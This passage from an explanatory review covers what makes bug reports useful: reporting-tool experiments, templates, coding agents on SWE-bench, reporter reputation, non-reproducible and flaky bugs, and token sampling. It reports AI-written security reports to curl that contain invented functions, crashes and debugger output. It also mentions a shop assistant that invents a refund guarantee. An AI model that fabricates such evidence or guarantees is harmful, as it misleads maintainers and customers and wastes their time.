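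Studies that measure speed only among fixed bugs can also make good steps appear to slow fixes down. Good steps may allow developers to fix difficult bugs that they would otherwise have abandoned, and those bugs enter the comparison with long lifetimes. Alam and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping unresolved issues in their analysis of speed, but they had no measure of how hard each bug was and present their results only as associations.

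### Experiments with reporting tools

An experiment can hold the bug constant and change only the report. Two user studies of guided reporting tools came close to this, but they measured whether other people could reproduce the bugs, and no one tried to fix them.

*Enhancing Bug Reports for Mobile Apps* (Moran, 2015) tested FUSION, a bug-reporting tool for Android apps. FUSION explores an app in advance and records its screens and buttons. The reporter then builds each step from menus of possible actions and components, and the finished report includes screenshots. Eight people watched videos of 15 real bugs and reported them, four using FUSION and four using the ordinary form in Google Code's issue tracker. Twenty graduate students then tried to reproduce the bugs from the reports, with ten minutes for each.

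Fazzini, Moran and colleagues (2022) tested EBUG, a successor to FUSION, in *Enhancing Mobile App Bug Reporting via Real-time Understanding of Reproduction Steps*. Users type steps as ordinary text, and EBUG suggests how to complete each step and what the next one might be. Ten people each reported five bugs with EBUG and five with FUSION. Ten professional app developers then tried to reproduce the bugs, again with a ten-minute limit.

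| Study | Source of the report | Successful attempts | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran | FUSION | 107 of 120 (89%) | 2 min 55 s |
| Moran | Google Code form | 97 of 120 (81%) | 1 min 46 s |
| Moran | Original public report | 49 of 60 (82%) | 1 min 59 s |
| Fazzini and colleagues | EBUG | 37 of 40 (93%) | 2 min 26 s |
| Fazzini and colleagues | FUSION | 32 of 40 (80%) | 3 min 46 s |
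| Fazzini and colleagues | Original public report | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 min 5 s |

FUSION helped inexperienced reporters the most. Students failed to reproduce 15 of 60 bugs from reports that inexperienced reporters wrote on the ordinary form, but only 8 of 60 from those written with FUSION. For experienced reporters, the failures fell from 8 to 5. But reports took an average of 6 minutes 33 seconds to write with FUSION, compared with 3 minutes 14 seconds on the form. Readers also needed longer to work through the extra detail. EBUG reduced the writing time by 31% compared with FUSION.

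The EBUG reports used in the three failed attempts were missing two, six and seven steps respectively, even though EBUG was designed to prevent such gaps. Fazzini and colleagues suspect that the missing steps caused the failures, but the developers did not say why their attempts failed.

Both studies are small, and in a simple test neither FUSION's advantage over the form nor EBUG's advantage over FUSION is statistically significant at the 5% level. In Moran's study, only four people wrote the reports for each system, so some of the difference may come from the individual reporters. Fazzini and colleagues reduced this problem by having every reporter use both tools. Reporters in both studies had just watched a video of the failure, whereas real users often have to remember what they did before something went wrong.

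The results point in the same direction as those of the BugScribe experiment. How often better steps lead to a repair depends on how often reproduction was the obstacle. Even the original public reports were good enough in at least three-quarters of attempts.

### Templates on GitHub

Many GitHub projects give reporters a template with headings for reproduction steps, expected behaviour and so on. *GIRT-Model* (2024) summarises an earlier study in which the average time to resolve an issue was 381 days without a template and 103 days with one. The number of comments per issue also fell, from 4.95 to 4.32, possibly because developers had fewer questions to ask. Another study it summarises found that developers resolved bug reports faster when the reports were written with a template.

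Adding a few headings seems unlikely to cut the average resolution time from 381 days to 103. If the comparison is between issues filed before and after a template was introduced, the later issues have had less time to stay open. Suppose a project adopted its template a year before the researchers collected their data. No issue filed since then could have taken more than 365 days to resolve, while older issues could have taken many years, so the average would fall sharply even if the template had no effect.

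The number of new issues per month also dropped after projects adopted templates. Developers may have been faster because they had fewer issues to deal with, or because the form deterred people with vague complaints. Projects may also introduce templates as part of a wider effort to organise their work. The evidence on how templates affect the reports themselves is more modest. Sülün and colleagues (*GitHub Template Repositories*, 2026) analysed 350 templates from 100 projects, consulted practitioners, and concluded that templates save reporters time and improve the information they provide, which doesn't show that issues get fixed more often or sooner.

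### Coding agents as readers of reports

Developers now give many issues to coding agents, AI systems that read an issue, explore the code, write a change and run tests. Agents should be well suited to research on report quality because a researcher can give one agent the same issue many times and use tests to check whether each repair works.

Tasks usually come from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) explains that some of the tasks proved unsolvable, partly because the issues left out too much information. OpenAI therefore released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked. It is a fairer test of agents, but it is less useful for studying bad reports because the checks removed some of the worst ones.

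*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) selected 163 tasks from more than 2,000 candidates. Even in this selected set, issues left an average of 4.53 points implicit that were critical to writing a correct change.

The wording of an issue seems to matter much less than the size of the task. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks that an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted up to eight times each, and tried to predict which ones the agent would solve at least once. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved task is ranked above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

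| Information used for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the issue | 0.599 |
| Size and layout of the project's code | 0.839 |
| Size and spread of the correct change | 0.846 |
| All three | 0.863 |

Wording mattered most for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one feature of the text was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of these tasks, compared with 27% of the easiest and 7% of the hardest. This makes sense, because a clearer description can only change the result if the agent could otherwise either succeed or fail. But Al-Haque and Johnson measured features such as length, sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns, not whether the issue had reproduction steps, so their results provide little evidence about the value of steps.

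*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) examined 3,180 code changes that GitHub's Copilot agent had proposed in response to issues, and whether projects accepted them. A language model scored each issue on 32 criteria, including whether it gave concrete steps or a minimal example to reproduce or confirm the problem. Projects accepted more changes when the issue was short, had a narrow scope, and gave guidance on the relevant files and how to make the change. Reproduction steps are not among the main findings. Many of the issues requested new features, for which steps would be irrelevant. Narrow tasks are also easier to complete, however well someone describes them.

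*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding* (2026) reports that an agent called icat-agent, running on the model MiniMax M2.5, resolved 82.9% of the SWE-bench Verified issues with high-quality descriptions and 77.4% of those with low-quality ones. The low-quality descriptions gave weaker information about where the fault was, how to repair it or how to reproduce it. A simpler agent using the same model resolved 73.4% of the low-quality group, so a better agent can make up for some of what a report lacks. However, the two groups contain different bugs, so the 5.5-point gap could partly reflect differences in difficulty.

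*SWE-Doctor* (2026) provides the best evidence that reproduction itself leads to repairs. It describes an agent that writes tests to reproduce a bug, then runs them and uses what happens inside the program to guide its repair. The agent resolved 75.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 2.0 and 3.9 percentage points more than two baseline agents. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, its advantage was 8.0 to 8.9 points. The agents attempted the same issues, so easier bugs or better reporters can't explain the difference.

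Extra computation might explain some of the gain. SWE-Doctor cost $0.43 per issue on SWE-bench Verified, about twice as much as either baseline, though on SWE-bench Pro it cost only 23% more than one of them. The agents all worked from the same issues, so the gain comes from reproductions that SWE-Doctor created itself. If a reporter supplied a working reproduction, SWE-Doctor would presumably have less work to do.

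## Does it matter who files the report?

Reports from people with a good track record tend to fare better, but it is much less clear that those people write better reports. On Mozilla's tracker, developers fixed most of the bugs that other developers reported but only 13% of those from ordinary reporters, according to *user feedback in software evolution*, Ko and Chilana's 2010 talk about their study of 496,766 reports. The gap might exist because reporters improve with practice, because people whose reports fail leave early, or because developers pay more attention to names they know.

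### Measuring a reporter's record

Zimmermann and colleagues define a reporter's experience as the number of reports that person had filed before the current one. Reputation is roughly the share of those earlier reports that ended as FIXED. They took the formula from Hooimeijer and Weimer's study of Firefox:

reputation = (earlier reports that ended as FIXED) ÷ (all earlier reports + 1)

| Hypothetical reporter | Experience | Ended as FIXED | Reputation |
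|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
| One success | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Regular | 20 | 15 | 15 ÷ 21 = 0.71 |
| Persistent but never successful | 30 | 0 | 0 ÷ 31 = 0 |

The added 1 avoids division by zero and stops a single success from earning a perfect score. It also gives a newcomer the same score as someone who has filed 30 reports without success.

The formula counts a correct duplicate as a failure. In Ko and Chilana's data, 42% of ordinary reporters' reports were duplicates, and 73% of those duplicates pointed to a bug that developers fixed. So about 31% of ordinary reporters' reports correctly identified a bug that developers fixed but counted as failures, more than twice the 13% that counted as successes. Many of these duplicates were still of little use to developers, who often had a patch already.

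Reputation is also based only on the reports a person files. *Measuring Bug Reporter's Reputation and Its Effect on Bug Resolution Time Prediction* proposes a measure that counts all of a reporter's activity on the tracker.

### Does a good record predict a repair?

The clearest evidence that it matters comes from a 2010 study of Windows Vista and Windows 7 at Microsoft by Guo and colleagues. Developers were more likely to fix bugs reported by people with higher reputations, and fixed them faster. They were also more likely to fix a bug when the people involved were on the same team and worked near each other.

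Hooimeijer and Weimer's Firefox model, which used the reporter's reputation among other features, was correct about 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers fix bugs sooner when the reporter has a high reputation, but Bhattacharya and Neamtiu (2011), in *Bug-fix Time Prediction Models*, point out that the study never tested the link between reputation and speed on its own.

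Bhattacharya and Neamtiu studied 512,474 bug reports from five open-source projects. They correlated each reporter's reputation with the percentage of that reporter's bugs that developers eventually fixed, and with the average time a fix took.

| Project | Correlation with percentage fixed | Correlation with time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| SeaMonkey | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Thunderbird | 0.05 | 0.33 |
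| Eclipse | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Chrome | 0.15 | 0.09 |

They concluded that reputation has no influence in open source, where each bug gets equal attention whoever reports it. This is hard to accept at face value, because reputation is itself close to the percentage of a person's reports that ended as FIXED, so the first column should contain high numbers almost by definition. On their graphs, the percentage fixed goes no higher than 8% for Firefox and 0.6% for Eclipse, which is far too low for a share of each person's own reports. They may have measured each person's share of all the project's repairs, which would depend mostly on how many reports the person filed.

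The second column also contains a moderate correlation, 0.48 for Eclipse. It is positive, so repairs tended to take longer when the reporter had a higher reputation, perhaps because skilled reporters find harder bugs. Whatever the reason, the study is weaker evidence against Guo and colleagues' result than its conclusion suggests.

In *Chaff from the wheat* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020), the reporter's experience and the report's text were the most important groups of features for predicting whether a report was valid, meaning that it described a real bug. The study used a larger set of features, 33 in all, on 560,697 reports. The other groups covered the reporter's links to other people on the tracker and the report's completeness and readability. The average AUC was 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Completeness was not among the most important groups, which fits Dal Sasso and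 colleagues' finding that filling in more fields had little relation to a report's lifetime.

Zou, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Bug Fixing Rate*, calculated the share of each reporter's closed reports that ended as FIXED in each year for Eclipse and Mozilla, leaving out anyone with fewer than ten reports that year. The number of reports a person filed correlated with that share at no more than about 0.4 in any year, and usually much less. The number of bugs the person had personally fixed correlated more strongly, especially at Mozilla, where the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.75 in every year from 1999 to 2014.

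That second result is less impressive than it looks, because developers can fix the bugs they report. A developer may file a report only to record a repair already under way. Zou and colleagues say they cannot explain the cause.

They also found that reporters with higher fix rates usually had their reports closed sooner. But on both projects, FIXED reports closed faster than other reports, so a reporter with a high fix rate would have a shorter average closing time even if developers treated all reporters alike.

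### Do experienced reporters write better reports?

These studies all measure outcomes. Zimmermann and colleagues instead examined quality directly, comparing reporters' records with developers' ratings of 100 Eclipse reports. The rank correlation with quality was 0.204 for experience and 0.132 for reputation. With a sample of this size, the correlation for experience is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one for reputation is not distinguishable from it. Report length correlated more strongly with quality, at 0.371, probably because longer reports contain more of the stack traces and patches that developers like.

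Adding the report's length and the reporter's experience and reputation as inputs to the software that predicted developers' ratings didn't reliably improve its predictions. One type of model went from 45 correct predictions to 49, and another fell from 42 to 35.

Newcomers wrote some of the best and some of the worst reports in the sample. Measuring experience by counting earlier reports misses what a person already knows, because a professional programmer filing a first report counts as having no experience. Developers seem to care about that knowledge, since they gave higher ratings to reports that showed an understanding of the program. Zimmermann and colleagues examined the five Eclipse reports on which developers and reporters disagreed most. Developers rated all five higher than the reporters did, and IBM employees had written three of them. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Expert*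 compared reports by experts and non-experts and found that their wording differed enough to change the results of a tool that searches for the relevant code.

### Learning, leaving or trust

Ko and Chilana believe that bug reporting is a skill and that open trackers cultivate it. Half of the successful reports from Mozilla's ordinary reporters came from about 8,000 people, or 6% of that group. Ko and Chilana describe these people as effective writers who had trained over several years. But by the talk's percentages, they filed about 17,000 successful reports, or roughly two per person. That isn't much success to learn from, although some of them must have had far more.

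Of the studies covered here, only the one by Zou and colleagues followed the same people over time. They selected the 85 Eclipse reporters and 220 Mozilla reporters who had filed reports in every year from 2004 to 2013, and found that the fix rates for their reports rose. They took this as a sign that people get better at reporting. But fix rates for the whole project rose as well, from 52% to 77% at Eclipse and from 24% to 65% at Mozilla. The people they followed were also an unusual group, making up about 0.2% of everyone who had ever filed a report on either project.

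Reporters can appear to improve with experience simply because less successful ones quit. Suppose there are 100 newcomers whose abilities never change. Developers fix 60% of the bugs reported by half of them and 20% of those reported by the other half, so the average for first reports is 40%. If everyone whose first report fails gives up, 30 of the better reporters and 10 of the worse ones remain, and the average for second reports rises to 50%.

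Real reporters drop out at least as often. Ko and Chilana found that 64% of email addresses in their data appeared on only one report, and they suspect that early bad experiences discourage people from reporting again.

A third possibility is trust, since a busy triager may be more likely to keep reading a report when the name is familiar. The Microsoft result about teams fits this explanation, but it could also arise because colleagues can explain a bug in person. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study by Aranda and Venolia, who found that people at Microsoft discuss many bugs before anyone files a report and that some of the information never reaches the tracker, so a nearby developer may know more about a bug than the report contains.

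Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reporters learn | Raters who can't see names or dates prefer a person's tenth report to the same person's first |
| Unsuccessful reporters leave | People who stay wrote better first reports than people who left |
| Developers trust known names | The same report gets faster treatment under a familiar name than under an unknown one |

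The first two tests need only archived reports and people to rate them. Acharya and Ginde have published a set of reports with activity records for 19,351 Mozilla contributors, and suggest using the records to study how experience affects report quality. The third test needs an experiment in which developers receive reports under false names, and they might reasonably object to that.

From the existing evidence, I think departures explain much of the pattern and learning explains some of it. Reputation is only weakly linked to rated quality, which suggests that trust may also play a part, but that finding comes from 100 reports from one project.

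### Reports of faults that don't exist

A well-formed report used to be evidence of its writer's skill and effort, because producing a debugger session or a crash log took both. Language models can now write a convincing imitation in seconds.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. From April 2019 the project paid bounties to people who reported security vulnerabilities. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg dissected a typical AI-written report. The function identified as the cause didn't exist, and the crash, the debugger session and the processor values it displayed were all made up. Yet the report appeared to contain the technical evidence that developers in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey valued highly.

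Checking such a report takes far longer than generating it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg explained that seven experienced maintainers handled three or four security reports a week. Assessing one usually involved several maintainers and could take from hours to several days. Only a small fraction of the reports were valid vulnerabilities. Not all of the rest were AI-written, and some described ordinary bugs.

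Stenberg tried several ways of discouraging the fakes, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software:

- A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four people did, and then everyone stopped admitting it.
- The project banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day.
- Public shaming helped a little.

The project finally stopped paying bounties, with 31 January 2026 as the last day, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". However, AI use was never a reliable sign of a bad report. When the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to coverage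 quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

By the autumn of 2026 the problem had changed. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports were now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". The end of the bounty may have helped, but the models had also improved. Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026 also described several days with about ten new vulnerability reports each, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that the project had asked to join sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), each came with a reproducer (a file or program meant to trigger the fault), and many included a suggested patch.

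So a report's polish no longer shows whether it is good. Stenberg's slides describe many of the new reports as technically correct about the bug but wrong about whether it threatens security. These reports take longer to assess than the old fakes because they usually have some merit. Several people often run the same tools and submit the same finding.

A reproducer is still informative, because a maintainer can run it without trusting whoever sent it. This check is less reliable for AI models. A developer who tries the steps in the kettle report once and sees nothing wrong can't tell whether the failure is intermittent or made up. When checking takes this much work, developers are more tempted to judge the reporter instead.

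### What a reputation filter would cost

The organisers of an AI flaw-finding event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, have called for a reputation system for reporters. Bugzilla has long had a mild version. According to Mozilla's *bug reporting*, when Mozilla's tracker held 110,000 reports, about a third had entered as unconfirmed, and some 1,100 trusted people could confirm them. Reports from unknown people had to wait for a check but could still be confirmed.

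A stricter filter could exclude people with bad records or admit only those with good ones. Excluding people fails when new accounts are free, as curl's experience with bans shows. Requiring a good record solves that problem but shuts out every genuine newcomer, because the formula gives them all a score of zero.

In Ko and Chilana's data, ordinary reporters filed about 268,000 reports, 54% of Mozilla's total, and developers fixed about 35,000 of them. Accepting reports only from developers would have more than halved the reading and lost those 35,000 reports, though other people would have reported some of the same bugs. Mozilla's quality-assurance team says that end users often don't reply to questions on its tracker, but that they report "many very real bugs".

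The loss could be worse for AI models, because what a model does depends on who is talking to it and how. Suppose the shop's assistant invents its guarantee mainly when customers write in imperfect English. Professional testers with excellent track records might never see it, and the customers who do will probably report it once, if at all, and never build up a track record. Knowing the subject also matters more than knowing how to report. A pharmacist may be the first to notice a wrong dose without knowing what a model version is.

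One commenter in Ko and Chilana's sample, who wrote "I'm a nursing student, not a programmer", had spent a long time isolating the email messages that triggered an error, but felt dismissed. A reputation score would have given this person's report low priority.

Projects can save time without judging reporters by their past. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that curl now asks people to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Curl has also limited every contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. *Some thoughts on improving Bugzilla* (2010) proposed flagging newcomers and people writing in a second language so that triagers would give them more help.

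If an AI developer does use reporters' reputations, it would be safer to use them to choose which reports staff read first, and to have staff read a random sample of the rest as well. If 1,000 reports from unknown people are waiting and 8 of a random 100 turn out to be valid, about 80 of the 1,000 are probably valid. This gives the developer a rough idea of how many valid reports it would miss if it ignored unknown reporters.

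## What happens to software bugs that nobody can reproduce?

Developers usually close the report, and very few of these reports lead to a fix of their own. Many still describe a real bug. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) found that developers most often cannot reproduce a bug because another change has already fixed it.

They searched the bug trackers of desktop Firefox, Firefox for Android, Eclipse, MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia), Moodle (a platform for online courses) and a Vancouver company that develops mobile apps. After excluding duplicate, invalid and unconfirmed reports, they had 188,319 left. Developers had labelled 32,124 of these (17%) as non-reproducible at some point. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% on desktop Firefox.

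Non-reproducible reports stayed active for a median of 154 days from filing to the last update, compared with 40 days for other reports. They involved about as many comments and people as other reports did. One Eclipse report drew 62 comments from 28 people trying to work out how to reproduce the bug. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suspect that developers are reluctant to close a report that may describe a real bug, or hope that somebody will add more information.

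Only 3% of the non-reproducible reports were later marked FIXED. The researchers read 120 of these and found that 66% had led to a change in the code. The other 34% had no code change of their own, so FIXED was probably the wrong label. If the sample is typical, developers eventually reproduced and fixed about 2% of the bugs they had marked non-reproducible.

The company was an exception, later fixing 17% of its non-reproducible bugs, compared with 1% for desktop Firefox. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suggest that commercial developers have more at stake and try harder. The company's own testers also filed some of its reports, and a developer can easily ask a colleague to demonstrate a failure.

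### Why attempts fail

Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 1,643 non-reproducible reports and assigned each one a single cause. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021), in *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?*, read 576 reports from Firefox and Eclipse and identified 11 causes. About a quarter of these reports had more than one cause. The table groups the less common causes together.

| Cause | Six trackers, to 2013 | Firefox, 2017–2019 | Eclipse, 2014–2019 |
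|---|---|---|---|
| Another change had probably repaired the bug | 45% | 27% | 31% |
| Different environment or outside software | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| Missing information | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Reporter misunderstood the intended behaviour | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Failure came and went | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| Request for a new feature, or a wrong setting | Not a separate cause | 5% | 22% |
| Other | 2% | 34% | 19% |

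The first column is only a rough guide to trackers in general, because the Vancouver company supplied 643 of the 1,643 reports but had only 2% of the non-reproducible reports in the whole study.

The studies disagree most about intermittent failures, perhaps partly because they sampled different kinds of reports. The later Firefox sample came from the browser's core, which includes video playback and page drawing, where many tasks run at once. The later study may also understate how common intermittent failures are. Its Firefox percentages add up to 100% even though some reports had several causes, so they appear to be shares of all the causes assigned rather than of reports. They fit a total of 328 causes across 250 reports. If so, 86 reports, or about a third, described an intermittent failure.

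The low figure for missing information in Firefox is also misleading. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2022) explain in *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce*, a longer article on the same research, that they collected only reports closed as WORKSFORME. Mozilla's triagers can close a report without steps as INCOMPLETE, so many of the worst reports would never have reached the sample.

### Four causes in practice

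A real bug can go unreproduced because the report lacks information. After Eclipse developers labelled one report non-reproducible, the reporter described the problem more precisely. A developer then found that clicking the "Apply" button several times triggered the failure, and prepared a fix. Facebook's engineers once turned away a report because it lacked the detail they needed to reproduce the problem, which was a real vulnerability that let anyone post on other people's walls.

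Developers often have to ask for such details. *Empirical Studies on Reducing Developers' Effort Spent on Resolving Software Issues* (Huang, 2017) found that developers asked questions in 25% to 47% of reports on Linux, Firefox and Eclipse.

Developers may be unable to reproduce a bug because their environment differs from the user's. One Firefox failure occurred when the computer lacked support for IPv6, a system of internet addresses. A user thought the problem had gone away, but the operating system had automatically loaded an IPv6 module. A developer whose computer also loaded the module could have followed the steps perfectly and seen nothing wrong. In another case, Firefox failed while importing data from Internet Explorer, apparently because of one web address that the user had once typed. The import worked for people who didn't have that address in their history.

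Some bugs are hard to reproduce because they depend on the timing of parallel tasks. Suppose one part of a program loads a user's saved search engines while another part draws the menu that lists them. The operating system decides when each part runs. If drawing starts before loading finishes, the menu is empty instead of complete, even though the user did exactly the same thing. On a developer's fast computer, loading may finish first almost every time, so the fault rarely appears.

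Real cases are harder to diagnose. A developer at the Vancouver company described one crash as "very random, hard to reproduce" and guessed that users were scrolling through a list of events faster than the app could keep up.

Some bugs can't be reproduced because an earlier change already fixed them. One Firefox reporter found that a bug had disappeared in version 15.0.1 and credited patches for two other bugs. In an Eclipse report, the developer remembered fixing the fault but couldn't find the original report. Neither case casts doubt on what the reporter saw. Developers often reserve the FIXED label for reports that have their own code change, which is how 45% of non-reproducible reports can concern repaired bugs when only 3% end up marked FIXED.

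The IPv6 problem might have looked random to a user who didn't know about the module, but it depended on a definite condition, as many timing bugs do. Once a developer knows which order of events causes a timing bug, they can insert a delay that forces that order and make the program fail every time. A language model's output, however, varies partly because the software picks tokens at random, so there may be no hidden condition to find.

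### How developers handle failures that come and go

Rahman and colleagues also asked 13 professional developers, four of them from Mozilla, about non-reproducible bugs. Twelve agreed that missing information was a cause, and ten agreed that intermittent failures were. This is weak evidence of how much each cause matters, because the developers only answered yes or no to causes the researchers had listed. The developers' descriptions of their own work are more useful.

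For an intermittent bug, developers look for system logs, ask the reporter for a crash dump (a copy of the program's memory when it failed) and search for colleagues who have seen something similar. They also give the bug low priority and close the report if nobody encounters the failure again within a set period, such as 12 weeks.

Firefox once applied a version of this rule automatically. A message warned that a report would close in two weeks unless somebody changed it, and said that bugs no second user had confirmed within three months were very unlikely to lead to a fix. Closing such reports may be a sensible way to ration developers' time, but the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that a bug isn't real. If a failure affects each user about once a year, we should expect three months to pass without a second user confirming it.

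Developers have the same trouble with their own automated tests. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Teams normally run their tests after every change, and a new failure suggests that the change broke something, but a flaky test may fail for unrelated reasons. It may wait two seconds for a reply that occasionally takes three, rely on data that another test left behind, or use random numbers.

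Teams usually start by running the failed test again. If it passes on the same code, the team knows that something varies between runs, but not whether the fault lies in the test or in the program. Teams that accept the second result without investigating can let real bugs through. A new bug that makes a program fail in one run out of ten will get through 99.9% of the time if the team accepts any change that passes at least once in three attempts.

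Other methods reduce the variation:

- **Recording the environment.** A team can run its tests in a container, a package that holds the program together with specific versions of the software it needs. Everyone then tests nearly the same thing, although hardware and outside services can still differ.
- **Recording the run.** A tool called rr records a program's execution during testing, so a developer can replay a failure that happened only once.
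- **Controlling random numbers.** Programs usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. A test that logs its seed lets a developer repeat the sequence that led to a failure. Always using one seed is less wise, because the test will then never try the sequences that cause other failures.

The 13 developers identified bugs that depend on an unknown seed as especially hard to reproduce. One developer wanted a tool that would run a task many times and report details such as memory use. Such a tool would also be useful for AI model failures.

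### Bugs in machine-learning code

Machine-learning code is an intermediate case between ordinary software and the behaviour of a finished model. Programmers can correct its mistakes as they would in any other code, but it often trains a neural network that starts from random values, so the same code can produce a slightly better or worse model each time it runs.

The widely repeated figure that about 3% of machine learning bugs are reproducible comes from *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 1,777 bugs from GitHub and 1,296 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The paper's percentages correspond to 62 and 38 bugs, exactly the numbers in the collection of 100 test bugs published with it. The 3% therefore seems to be the share of bugs that passed the selection for that collection, and it doesn't show that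 people tried and failed to reproduce the other 97%.

By contrast, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, reproduced 148 of the 165 bugs they tried (90%). The bugs were in code for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. If the first person couldn't reproduce a bug within an hour, a second person tried. The work took about 280 hours.

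This success rate is as unrepresentative as the 3%, but in the other direction. The researchers chose Stack Overflow questions that included code and had an accepted answer, so somebody had usually understood the problem already. They also drew some bugs from the collection by Morovati and colleagues, who had already reproduced them.

For bugs that produced an error message, Shah and colleagues checked whether they got the same message. Many bugs produce no message and just make the model learn badly. For these, the researchers ran the code five times with different seeds, averaged a performance measure such as accuracy, and counted the bug as reproduced if the average was within 5% of the reported figure. They allowed this margin because earlier research had found that results could vary by 3% to 7% even with the same code and data.

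A match is weaker evidence here than with an error message, because many different faults can produce the same poor accuracy. But the method changes the usual test in an important way, since the developer compares a measurement from several runs, rather than the result of one run, with a measurement in the report.

### Which information helped

The researchers recorded what was in the reports of the bugs that they reproduced:

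| Information | Share of reproduced bugs |
|---|---|
| Logs, including error messages and training results | 88% |
| Code | 82% |
| Description or sample of the data | 77% |
| Structure of the model | 58% |
| Training settings, such as the number of passes through the data | 48% |

These figures don't show how much each item helped, because there is no matching count for the 17 bugs that Shah and colleagues failed to reproduce. Still, an incomplete report can be enough to reproduce a bug. Only 9% of the code samples worked exactly as posted, and the researchers usually had to add missing parts, update old commands or choose plausible settings.

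The researchers often didn't need the original data either. One reporter explained in a sentence that each training example was a sequence of 80 numbers representing words, with a target between 1 and 3. Knowing the format was enough for the researchers to generate 1,000 random sequences and reproduce the bug.

In a follow-up experiment, 22 developers each tried to reproduce two bugs. Half received hints about which information to use, which changes to make to the code and which sentence of the report to focus on. They succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest, and took about a quarter less time. The difference is large, although the experiment used only eight bugs, all of which the researchers had already reproduced. Both groups worked on the same bugs, so the hints must have improved the attempts.

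Automated attempts show a similar gap. *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a bug report, searches the project's code and writes a script to trigger the failure. The agent reproduced 85 of 106 deep-learning bugs (80%) and failed on 21. The best of 24 simpler set-ups using language models reproduced 60% and failed on 42.

Some obstacles remain however good the agent is. Shah and colleagues note that RepGen may be unable to reproduce a valid bug that depends on private data, outside services or specialised hardware, because it can't recreate them. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a system that applies the same approach to AI agents by rebuilding the environment for a reported bug and writing a test to trigger it. The system covers faults in the harness, the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools, but not failures that come from the model itself.

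### What a failed attempt rules out

Failing to reproduce a bug is evidence against it only if the attempt would probably have triggered it if it existed. If a report says a button never works, a developer who follows complete steps on the reporter's version and sees the button work 20 times has good reason to doubt the report. A developer who tests a newer version learns only that the newer version seems fine, and one who lacks the reporter's data or settings may learn almost nothing.

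The label WORKSFORME covers all of these cases. It would be more useful if it came with the version, the environment and the number of attempts. Without those details, later readers can't tell whether the developer had much chance of finding a fault.

The same reasoning applies to the kettle report. A developer might try it once, a month later, and see the assistant correctly decline the refund. The shop may have switched models by then, which would be like a bug having already been fixed, or one attempt may have been too few to reproduce the failure. The developer could truthfully write "could not reproduce" even if the employee's report was right.

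## Why can the same prompt fail once and then succeed?

The main reason is sampling, the random choice of each token, which can produce the invented guarantee on one attempt and a correct reply on the next even if nothing else changes. Other conditions often change too. The company may have altered the model or its instructions, or the developer may have worded the request differently. The arithmetic inside the model can also depend on how busy the server is. A reporter can control some of these causes and record others, but a few are invisible to anyone outside the company that runs the model.

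### Sampling

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T) + … + exp(z_K ÷ T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential function, exp, is always positive, so even a token with a very low score could be selected. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

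*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example in which an AI agent handles a refund dispute. For simplicity, each of the agent's four possible actions is a single token.

| Action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
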